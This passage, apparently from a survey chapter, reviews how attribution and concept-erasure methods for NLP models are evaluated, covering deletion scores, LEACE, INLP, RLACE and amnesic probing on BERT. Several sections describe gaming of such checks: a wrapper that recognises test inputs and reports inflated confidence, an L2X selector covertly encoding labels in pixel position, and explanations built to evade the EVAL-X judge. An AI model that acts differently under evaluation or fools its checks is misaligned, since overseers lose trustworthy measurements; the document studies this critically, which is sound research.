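Most people would say the two adjectives decide this review. Each makes the other nearly redundant, so deleting them one at a time shows little of their effect, and scores that rely on single deletions favour the attribution that credits "film". Infidelity can favour either attribution, depending on which deletions it uses.

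### Searching for the best score

The film-first attribution is an example of occlusion, a method that measures a word's importance by deleting it. Its deletion rank correlation is bound to be perfect, because the score compares its values with the same drops they were taken from. Another score measures whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. With two classes, occlusion also gets the best possible result on this score, because if any single deletion changes the class, the one with the largest drop does. Zhou and Shah use these two cases to introduce a general property they call solvability. If a score needs only the model, the input and the explanation, anyone with the model can search for the explanation that scores best.

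They ran such a search for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. This score depends only on how the words are ranked, but a 19-word sentence, the average length in their data, has about 10^17 possible rankings, so they used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. This works because the score is a sum with one term for each k, so a partial ranking already has a partial score.

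They compared the result with five standard methods on a sentiment classifier. LIME deletes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. SHAP averages a word's effect over the orders in which words could be added. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation. Integrated gradients adds up this sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one.

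| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Even a search that kept only one partial ranking at a time reached 0.697, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. The first row is circular as evidence about explanations, because it shows only that a search for high scores found them. The other rows are not fully independent of the score either. LIME and SHAP, the best of the standard methods, compute their values from predictions on inputs with several words missing, and the score uses the same kind of predictions.

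### Zhou and Shah's defence of the winning explanations

Zhou and Shah tested in several ways whether an explanation tuned on a score does badly elsewhere, and concluded that the concern was largely unfounded.

Zhou and Shah first tested beam search on four other scores. Deleting words in its order of importance changed the predicted class after 25.2% of the words were removed, the lowest share of any method (LIME needed 28.1%). Deleting only its top-ranked word changed the predicted class in 25.0% of sentences, slightly below LIME's 25.5% and occlusion's 26.4%. Its deletion rank correlation was 0.438, behind LIME's 0.527 and occlusion, which automatically gets 1. The fourth score checks whether the prediction rises steadily as words are put back, starting with the least important. A random ranking beat every method on this score, which Zhou and Shah traced to a flaw in the score. All four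 scores come from deleting words and rerunning the same model, so doing well on them is only modest evidence that the search found something more general.

Beam search might also have exploited flukes, such as a word that matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence. If so, small changes to its ranking of the words should ruin its scores. Zhou and Shah tested this by adding random noise to the rankings. Beam search declined a little faster than the other methods on some scores, but it still had the best comprehensiveness when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

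Their best evidence comes from planted answers, which the search could not use. They inserted single words, inserted whole sentences such as "Not worth the money!", or altered small words throughout the review, for instance by changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" for one label and "a" for the other. They then measured the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. In the table, "both labels" means that every review had a planted cue, and "one label" means that only reviews with one of the two labels did.

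| What they planted | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| One word, one label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| A sentence, one label | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Altered small words, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Altered small words, one label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

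Beam search does respectably at finding the planted sentences, but it mostly loses the clear lead it had on the target score. It is the sole winner only when a planted sentence marks just one of the labels. Zhou and Shah point out that this setup matches how the target score works, since deleting the planted sentence turns the review into an ordinary example of the other label. When both labels have a planted sentence, the plain gradient method finds slightly more of the planted text than beam search, despite having the worst target score of the standard methods. Optimising the score still produced sensible explanations, but the size of a method's lead on the score is a poor guide to how well it finds the true cause.

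### Whether definitions and evaluations are interchangeable

Zhou and Shah draw a broader conclusion, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Any score defines an explanation method, namely "find the explanation that does best on this score". Any method also defines a score. If d(x) is the method's own explanation of x, one can score every other explanation e by

m(x, e) = −(distance between e and d(x))

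The method that supplied d is then guaranteed to win. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that using such a score to argue for the method would be circular. They propose studying the underlying ideas of importance without labelling some as methods and others as tests. They also propose judging explanations by whether they help people do something, such as find a model's errors.

The duality is mathematically sound, but it doesn't make all scores equally credible. A score based on distance from LIME's answer would persuade only someone who already trusted LIME. Comprehensiveness has wider appeal because it seems to measure how much the model depends on certain words. Someone who accepts that measure has good reason to use the search, as Zhou and Shah recommend. Whether to accept it depends on how much we can learn about a model's response to a whole review from its response to the same review with words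 missing.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that these two responses can have almost nothing to do with each other. They left the explanations alone and changed the model. Their explanations consisted of the top 10% of words, and they scored each one with a single deletion:

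comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the explanation)

sufficiency = f(explanation only) − f(x)

They reversed the usual sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both.

Incomplete reviews are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network to identify whether an input was a whole review, only the explanation, or only the remaining words, and which label the original model had predicted. Based on its output, a wrapper passed whole reviews to the original model as usual, but reported 100% confidence in the label when given only the explanation and 0% when given only the remaining words.

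On a dataset of film reviews, the wrapper left the accuracy measure at 92.4 and didn't change the explanations of ordinary reviews, but it raised comprehensiveness for explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. The two scores add up to f(explanation only) − f(x without the explanation), which can't exceed 1. Averaged over four explanation methods, this sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78. One of the four methods picked words at random, and the wrapper raised its comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper.

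When someone deletes those words, the wrapped model's output collapses because the wrapper recognises the deletion, which never happens on a whole review. The scores are arguably correct for the wrapped model, but they measure its response to deletion rather than how it handles whole reviews. The experiment doesn't show that earlier studies had inflated scores, since researchers who compare explanation methods on a fixed model have no wrapper. The problem matters more when the people who supply a model also benefit from a good score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also fail a general standard that Hsia and colleagues set for benchmarks, which is that sustained effort to improve the score should bring real progress, as it did in image recognition.

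### Correlated inputs that fill the gap

Even without a wrapper, a model may respond oddly to a review with words removed because it wasn't trained on any. A drop in confidence then reflects both the loss of the words' information and the unfamiliarity of the remaining text. Similarly, replacing an internal component can itself disrupt the model.

Replacing the missing part with something plausible reduces the strangeness, but there are two ways to choose the replacement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set them out in a survey of the mathematics behind attributions. If S is the set of inputs that stay in place:

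marginal removal: average f over replacements drawn without regard to the values in S

conditional removal: average f over replacements that fit the values in S

The two agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are equal 90% of the time. The model outputs A and ignores B. When both are 1, the output is 1. Marginal removal replaces A with 0 or 1 equally often, so the average output falls to 0.5. Conditional removal chooses A's replacement given that B is 1, so the replacement is 1 with 90% probability and the average output falls only to 0.9. The model depends entirely on A, but conditional removal measures A's effect as 0.1 instead of 0.5 because B usually has the same value as A.

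SHAP can use either kind of removal. With marginal removal, it gives A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0. With conditional removal, it gives A 0.3 and B 0.2, so B gets credit for part of an output that the model computed without using B.

Conditional removal looks wrong in this example, but it has the advantage of keeping inputs close to realistic ones. Marginal removal often has to test the model on the combination A = 0, B = 1, which makes up only 5% of the data and whose counterpart in other datasets might be impossible. This simple model handles that combination correctly, but a trained network could output anything. Conditional removal reduces this problem but requires estimating how all the inputs depend on one another. It also measures something different, namely how much the expected output changes for someone who no longer knows A. That may be the right measure for a doctor deciding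 whether to order a test, but not for an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

The same choice arises with text. Zhou and Shah delete words, but they mention that a language model could fill the gap instead. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", a language model asked to replace "great" would probably supply another compliment, and the classifier's output would hardly change. This makes "great" look unimportant because the language model can infer a similar word from the rest of the sentence.

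### Retraining after removal

A different remedy is to train a new model on incomplete inputs, so that incomplete test inputs resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to do this. It takes every training and test example, deletes the inputs that an attribution ranks as most important, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls.

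But as Hsia and colleagues note, the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Retraining also lets the new model use correlated inputs in place of the deleted ones. If the correct label in the example above is always A, the original model is right every time. After someone deletes A and retrains, the new model learns to use B and is right 90% of the time, so accuracy falls by only ten points even though the original model depended only on A. The drop measures how much A adds to the other data, as conditional removal does.

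Retraining has another weakness when the explanation's choice of inputs can itself reveal the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few parts of it, and a predictor predicts the label from those parts alone. When the selector picked a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although no single pixel's value contains enough information to do that. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded it in the position of the pixel it picked. Each image has 784 pixels, which is more than enough positions to encode ten digits.

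Jethani and colleagues prove that the training rewards encoding the label in the choice of features. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalises each extra feature selected, then the best solution never selects more than one feature. A model retrained on the selected features could learn the same code, so it would also give the explanation a good score.

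### A separate judge, and two ways past it

They propose EVAL-X, an evaluation model that cannot learn the code. They train it on correctly labeled inputs, using a coin flip to decide whether to hide each part, so the pattern of hidden parts is unrelated to the label during training. EVAL-X then predicts the label from the parts that an explanation selected. On the digits, accuracy with L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

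In the same paper, Jethani and colleagues introduced an explanation method, REAL-X, which kept 86.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. This success is partly circular, because REAL-X trains a predictor on randomly masked inputs, exactly as EVAL-X does, and then trains its selector to do well on that predictor. Two radiologists provided more independent support. They ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method 2.29. This is good evidence that the regions REAL-X selects are medically relevant, though the radiologists could not know whether a model had used them.

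Hsia and colleagues then built explanations that encode the prediction and still score well with the judge. Neither method uses any information from the model except the label it predicted for the film review.

One method selects the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label, based on how often each word occurs under each label in the training data. The judge reached 83.7% accuracy with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the model itself. Hsia and colleagues counted an encoding as detected if the judge's score fell by more than 10%, so these explanations escaped detection. Shorter ones were detected, since the judge reached only 61.5% with a single word.

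The other method queries the judge on individual words of the review until it finds one from which the judge predicts the desired label, and uses that word as the explanation. The judge's accuracy then equals the model's. Because the training recipe is public, someone without access to the judge can train four imitations of it and use their combined vote instead. Explanations built this way passed both of EVAL-X's measures once they contained 50 words or more.

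Finding a word that the judge scores highly is just optimisation on the score, and a long text is likely to contain one. The typical words, however, are evidence about the label. "Excellent" does suggest a positive review, so the judge correctly predicts one. Hsia and colleagues note that EVAL-X is less about explaining the model than about justifying the label, and these explanations justify the label quite well. They are no evidence about how the model reached its answer, because nobody examined that process.

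### Tests with planted answers

EVAL-X can miss a false explanation, but a test on data where the correct inputs are known would expose it. Jethani and colleagues ran such a test on artificial data with eleven inputs. The sign of the eleventh input decided which of two other groups of inputs determined the label, so the eleventh input mattered in every case. L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, because the choice of group already encoded the sign for the predictor. REAL-X selected it every time. On one of the datasets, a third method, INVASE, predicted slightly more accurately than REAL-X (71.3% against 70.1%) but selected the eleventh input in only 41% of cases.

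Even when the data contains a planted cue, a trained model might rely on something else. *AttributionLab*, a 2023 test environment, removes that doubt by setting the network's weights by hand as well as designing the data. If a method points to the wrong inputs there, the method is at fault. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works, because a network simple enough to write by hand may not pose the difficulties of a large trained one.

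### Controlling how much of the input remains

Two attributions can also get different scores because they lead the test to delete different amounts. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in a pair of "soft" scores for language models. These scores treat a word's value, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping it. The sufficiency version is

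soft sufficiency = (change from blanking everything − change after the random deletions) / (change from blanking everything)

with negative results set to zero. Here higher is better, and "change" is the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after.

A method that gives every word a high value keeps more of the text, so the output changes less. On long film reviews, the methods in the comparison kept from 8 to 80 words on average. Random values kept the most words and scored 0.132, while six established methods scored between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, scored higher than random values, at 0.138.

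Their correction raises all of a method's values to a power α, chosen so that the values average a fixed target π and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and combine the results. With this control, random values had the lowest average sufficiency of all the methods on both language models tested, as they should.

The comprehensiveness version improved less. On one of the two models, random values still beat three of the eight real methods. Huang and Chan's own method came first on both models, though its lead on one was only 0.520 to 0.517. They acknowledge designing it to produce the evenly calibrated values that suit these scores. They also report that the real methods generally beat random values only when the test kept more than half of the text. They don't know whether this is because the methods misrank the top words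 or because the model needs more context.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output, rather than by deletion. They reason that a good description of how a model uses its inputs should be enough to make this prediction. For tables of numerical data, they turn each explanation into one curve per input, showing how much that input raises or lowers the output at each value. To predict the output for a new case, they add up the curves' values for its inputs, fitting only the overall level. The score is R² on unseen data, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the model and 0 for doing no better than always predicting the average.

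Averaged over 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Partial dependence, which finds each input's curve by setting that input to a fixed value in every case and averaging the model's outputs, scored 0.702. Shuffling the values along each curve made every score negative, so unlike some of the scores above, this one does not reward meaningless explanations. Selbæk and Hammer ran a similar damage test on established scores. Infidelity failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and two scores that reward simple or sparse explanations rated the damaged version higher than the intact one.

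Selbæk and Hammer say their evaluation is not circular because the explanation never uses the test data, but that rules out only memorisation. They prove that when the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible approximation of the model by a sum of single-input effects. Partial dependence is therefore guaranteed to win in that case, as optimal ablation is among total ablations, and SHAP came out 0.005 behind on artificial data with independent inputs. The guarantee does not hold for the real datasets, whose inputs are correlated, and SHAP led on 12 of those 13. Someone who wanted to win could fit a sum of curves directly to the model's outputs.

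Selbæk and Hammer also tested a control that used no attributions. They drew each curve by averaging the model's own outputs at each value of the input, and they allowed rescaling for every method. The control curves scored 0.781 on average, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP, so only the small difference can count in favour of the attributions.

They warn against a circular test that predicts the model's output on a new case by averaging the totals of the SHAP values for similar cases. The predictions depend only on the totals, so invented values with the same totals would give exactly the same predictions. Because the SHAP values for any case always add up to the model's output minus its average output, the test would measure how well the model's outputs on similar cases predict each other.

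### When every score picks a different winner

Sound scores can still disagree after these repairs. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case in which a different explanation of the same output does best on each of three scores. A model with four inputs outputs 20, and resetting the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The three explanations differ in which two inputs they rank highest.

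| Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that ranks inputs 1 and 2 highest lists the four drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero, yet it does worst on both other scores. Keeping only those two inputs leaves the model with a score of 1 out of 20. The scores disagree even though there is no noise, nobody has tuned anything, and restoring an input never lowers the model's score.

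Shanklin and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the same ambiguity as the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency: people use a list of important inputs to make different claims. Infidelity tests another of these claims, that the values predict changes in the output. They think better measurement can't settle the disagreement, because someone first has to decide what the explanation is for.

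Their lending example shows how this choice can affect an applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice, but it would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting just one would then change nothing, so the notice would mention neither.

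## Removing a concept while disturbing little else

Deleting a word from a review removes everything the word conveyed, but many questions concern a single property, such as whether a language model uses a noun's grammatical number when it chooses a verb. A probe can show that the activations contain this property, though not that the model uses it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They removed properties from the last layer of BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. In one experiment, the input also included the word BERT had to predict. A probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to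 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to the effect of removal.

Any disturbance to the activations could lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Accuracy could also drop because the removal took out other properties along with the target. To check this, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property, retrained its final step, and looked at whether accuracy recovered. Removing the basic part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after removing random directions, and returning the labels raised it to 97.3%.

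### What each eraser minimises

Elazar and colleagues removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear probe with weights w, minimising the probe's prediction error, and then subtracts from each activation x its component along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

The probe now gives the same output for every input. INLP trains a new probe on what is left, removes the new probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common class. Each removal is the smallest change that disables the current probe, but INLP does not minimise the number of directions removed or the total change.

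RLACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fixes the number of directions k in advance and searches for all of them together. The search is a game in which a probe θ tries to minimise its loss and a projection P, which deletes k directions, tries to maximise it:

min over θ, max over P, of the loss of θ on Px

RLACE therefore maximises the loss of the best remaining probe. The researcher has to choose k, the number of directions removed, separately, by finding the smallest value that brings the probe's accuracy down to about chance. On short biographies, removing one direction lowered a gender probe's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, while INLP had to remove around 100 directions. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.1% to 78.9% after RLACE and to 71.9% after INLP.

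Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, minimise the size of the edit itself. Among all edits of the form r(x) = Px + b, LEACE picks the one that solves

minimise the average of ‖r(x) − x‖², subject to Cov(r(x), Z) = 0

where Z is the property's label. Zero covariance means that every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a class depends only on that average, so once the averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, which covers the usual ways of training a probe. The solution is an exact formula that needs no training. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) draws the same contrast between LEACE's condition on covariance and RLACE's contest with a predictor.

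To illustrate the difference, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, N + T and T. N is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and T is +1 for past tense and −1 for present. All four combinations are equally common. The aim is to remove N. The best probe for N subtracts the second number from the first, which gives N exactly.

| Eraser | Activation afterwards | Average squared change | Best linear probe, number | Best linear probe, tense |
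|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (T + N/2, T + N/2) | 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| RLACE, one direction | (0, T) | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| LEACE | (T, T) | 1 | 50% | 100% |

INLP's first round removes the direction the probe used but leaves part of N behind, and its second round removes everything that is left. RLACE can only use orthogonal projections, so it deletes the whole first number. LEACE can also use oblique projections, so it subtracts exactly N.

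### The smallest edit and the smallest effect

On a real model, the result can depend more on the eraser than on the property being erased. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with three erasers. One of them, mean projection, deletes the directions that separate each class's average activation from the average of the rest. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that a single projection of this kind hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

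All three erasers reduced linear probes to roughly chance accuracy. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
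| Basic part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Removing syntactic role makes a difference of 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE. Syntactic role ranks as the most important property with INLP, but detailed part of speech ranks first with the other two erasers. A researcher might prefer LEACE because it hardly changes the model's behaviour, and then report that BERT hardly needs syntactic role, but this finding would partly result from that preference.

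Belrose and colleagues come close to this reasoning. They erased part of speech from every layer of seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older eraser that also defeats linear probes. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They attribute SAL's larger increase to collateral damage and conclude that SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. But SAL might also have removed more of what the model uses to represent part of speech, and the larger loss is consistent with both explanations. Their main conclusion, that language models rely heavily on part of speech, is less vulnerable to this problem, because preferring erasers with small effects would make part of speech look less important. The same preference could wrongly support a conclusion that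 a concept hardly matters.

LEACE has a better justification, which doesn't involve behaviour at all. Compare two ways to choose an eraser:

- smallest edit: minimise the change in the activations, subject to Cov(r(x), Z) = 0
- smallest effect: minimise the change in the model's output, subject to the same condition

Choosing the removal with the smallest effect is circular as evidence that the concept matters little, because the researcher has minimised the quantity that the experiment reports. A large effect that remains after minimisation would still be good evidence that the model depends on what was removed, as with optimal ablation. Choosing the smallest edit avoids the circularity, because the edit must stop every linear probe from detecting the concept, however much that harms the model, and researchers choose it before measuring the harm.

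In practice the two choices can lead to similar erasers. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest edit under every quadratic measure of distance at once, including one that weights each direction by how much it affects the output. If the rest of the network were linear, and the effect were the squared change in its output, LEACE would therefore have the smallest effect of any eraser of its type. Real networks are not linear, but LEACE's advantage over SAL is still roughly what one would expect from its construction. The absolute size of LEACE's effect remains informative, though it is probably close to the lowest that any linear eraser would give.

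Dobrzeniecka and colleagues rely on controls instead of the size of the effect. Removing syntactic role with LEACE caused a drop of 7.3 points, against 0.4 for random directions. With INLP, random directions did more damage than targeted ones, so the large drop from INLP is not evidence that BERT uses syntactic role. After they returned the labels, accuracy recovered to about 97% with LEACE and mean projection but only to 87% with INLP. An eraser that did nothing would also pass this recovery test, since the model would have nothing to recover, but it would do no more damage than random directions.

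### Traces that survive linear removal

A small effect can also mean that the property was not removed. Suppose a neuron is 0 when a property is absent, and either −1 or +1, equally often, when it is present. The neuron's average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE's condition already holds and LEACE does not change the neuron. A later layer that takes the absolute value can still recover the property perfectly. Applying LEACE would therefore have no effect even if the model's answer depended entirely on this neuron.

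Real activations also contain such traces. After RLACE removed gender from word vectors, linear probes did no better than guessing, but two kinds of nonlinear classifier still identified gender with over 90% accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to detect it too.

The property may also survive within subgroups. If, along some direction, female nurses have higher activations than male nurses but female surgeons have lower activations than male surgeons, the differences can cancel out over the whole dataset. *Null It Out* warns of this problem and trains some of its probes on one profession at a time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes removal over the whole dataset from removal within each group of a task.

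Later layers sometimes recover a concept that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still predict it, with accuracy 6 to 13 points below usual. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer, working from first to last and fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed.

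### Damage to correlated properties

Removing a concept can also remove features that belong to the model's task. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied concepts that tend to occur together with the answer to the task. For example, sentences that contradict an earlier sentence often contain words such as "never". They proved that a probe for such a concept can rely partly on the task's features, even if the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy, because using both lets the probe separate the hardest examples by a wider margin.

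When the probe's direction draws on both the task feature and the concept feature, deleting it mixes the two. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a task feature m and a concept feature p, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). After INLP removes this direction, the first coordinate changes from m to 0.64m − 0.48p, so a classifier that read only that coordinate now depends on the concept as well.

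To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied. The classifiers had no reason to use the concept, so removing it should have had no effect. On the contradiction task, whenever the concept and the answer were correlated in the data used for INLP, INLP eventually reduced these classifiers to guessing. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that they relied on the concept. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the concept was sentence length, the classifier had become more sensitive to length by the time its accuracy began to fall.

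LEACE trains no probe, so the proof does not apply to it, but correlation still causes trouble. Suppose that in the earlier example with number and tense, N and T now agree in 90% of cases, so their correlation is 0.8. LEACE has to make both parts of the activation uncorrelated with number, which leaves (T − 0.8N, T − 0.8N). Whenever N and T agree, the tense signal shrinks from 1 to 0.2. A model that used tense and ignored number could therefore do worse after LEACE removed number.

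*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to preserve information about the task. Its method, SPLINCE, also keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. This is sensible for someone who wants a fair and accurate classifier. Using it in amnesic probing would be close to circular, because the experiment would measure how much task performance remains after an erasure designed to preserve task information.

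### Scoring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score the removal separately from its effect on the task. They used BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", should stay the same.

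They trained validation probes for both properties on sentences that the interventions had not used. They selected sentences in which the subject's grammatical number was unrelated to the other noun's, because otherwise a probe for one might have relied on the other, as in Kumar and colleagues' proof. On unaltered last-layer activations, the probes identified the subject's number correctly 99.4% of the time and the other noun's 88.4% of the time.

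The scores use total variation distance, δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with k possible values:

completeness of a removal = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(probe's output, equal probabilities)

completeness of a change = 1 − δ(probe's output, certainty of the new value)

selectivity = 1 − δ(output after, output before) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

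Selectivity is 1 − d/m, where d is how far the removal moves the output of the probe for the other noun, and m is the farthest that output could move. Suppose that after a removal the subject probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8. That is 0.3 from equal probabilities, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the other probe's probability of "plural" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is then 0.53.

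Besides INLP and RLACE, Canby and colleagues tested methods that change the number instead of removing it. AlterRep uses INLP's probes but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. (*MidSteer* (2026) describes this goal as reversing the sign of the covariance with the concept.) Three gradient methods adjust the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the desired value. The table shows each method's results in the last layer, at the setting with the highest reliability.

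| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (gradient) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (gradient) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (gradient) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP and RLACE have the highest selectivity, which Canby and colleagues attribute to both methods being designed to limit collateral damage. They point out that doing nothing would earn perfect selectivity but a completeness close to 0, because the subject probe would stay as confident as before. An ordinary average of the two scores would be about 0.50, almost as high as RLACE's 0.54. Reliability is their harmonic mean, which can't exceed twice the lower score, so doing nothing earns about 0.

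The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

### Whether low completeness means failed removal

The validation probes were not trained on erased activations, so their outputs on them are extrapolations. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every erased activation, completeness would be only 0.2, even though the probe's output would contain no information about the subject. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that it may explain the low scores of removal methods. They argue that the underlying problem is removal itself, because no English noun lacks number, whereas an activation whose number has been changed still corresponds to a real sentence.

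The target of equal probabilities is also debatable. About 70% of the subjects in the test set are singular, and the validation probes' training data kept the original proportions. If a probe predicted this base rate when it had no evidence, a perfect removal would score only 0.60 on completeness. Canby and colleagues defend equal probabilities by arguing that a validation probe should measure what BERT represents, not make the best prediction about the sentence. They accept that the base rate would be the right target for a probe trained on erased activations.

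Even with both problems, some of the shortfall may be real information about the number that INLP and RLACE left behind, because both methods are linear and the validation probes were nonlinear. With linear validation probes, both methods had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the order of the methods stayed the same. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

AlterRep's perfect completeness score also needs careful interpretation. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, so its higher score cannot come from finding the property more accurately. A probe becomes more confident as an activation moves further from the boundary, and the completeness score does not fall when the activation goes beyond anything BERT normally produces. Selectivity could reveal the damage, but here it measures only one other property, the number of the neighbouring noun. An edit that destroyed tense or meaning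 could still score well if that number remained readable.

### When a large effect counts as success

Canby and colleagues also compared each method's reliability with its effect on the task. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep eliminated nearly all of that accuracy at most settings. More reliable methods generally had larger effects, which the researchers take as a strong sign that their framework works. This is reasonable for subject number, which determines the English verb form and which BERT almost certainly uses. But researchers who always favoured methods with large effects would tend to find that every property matters, which is the opposite of the bias created by preferring gentle erasers.

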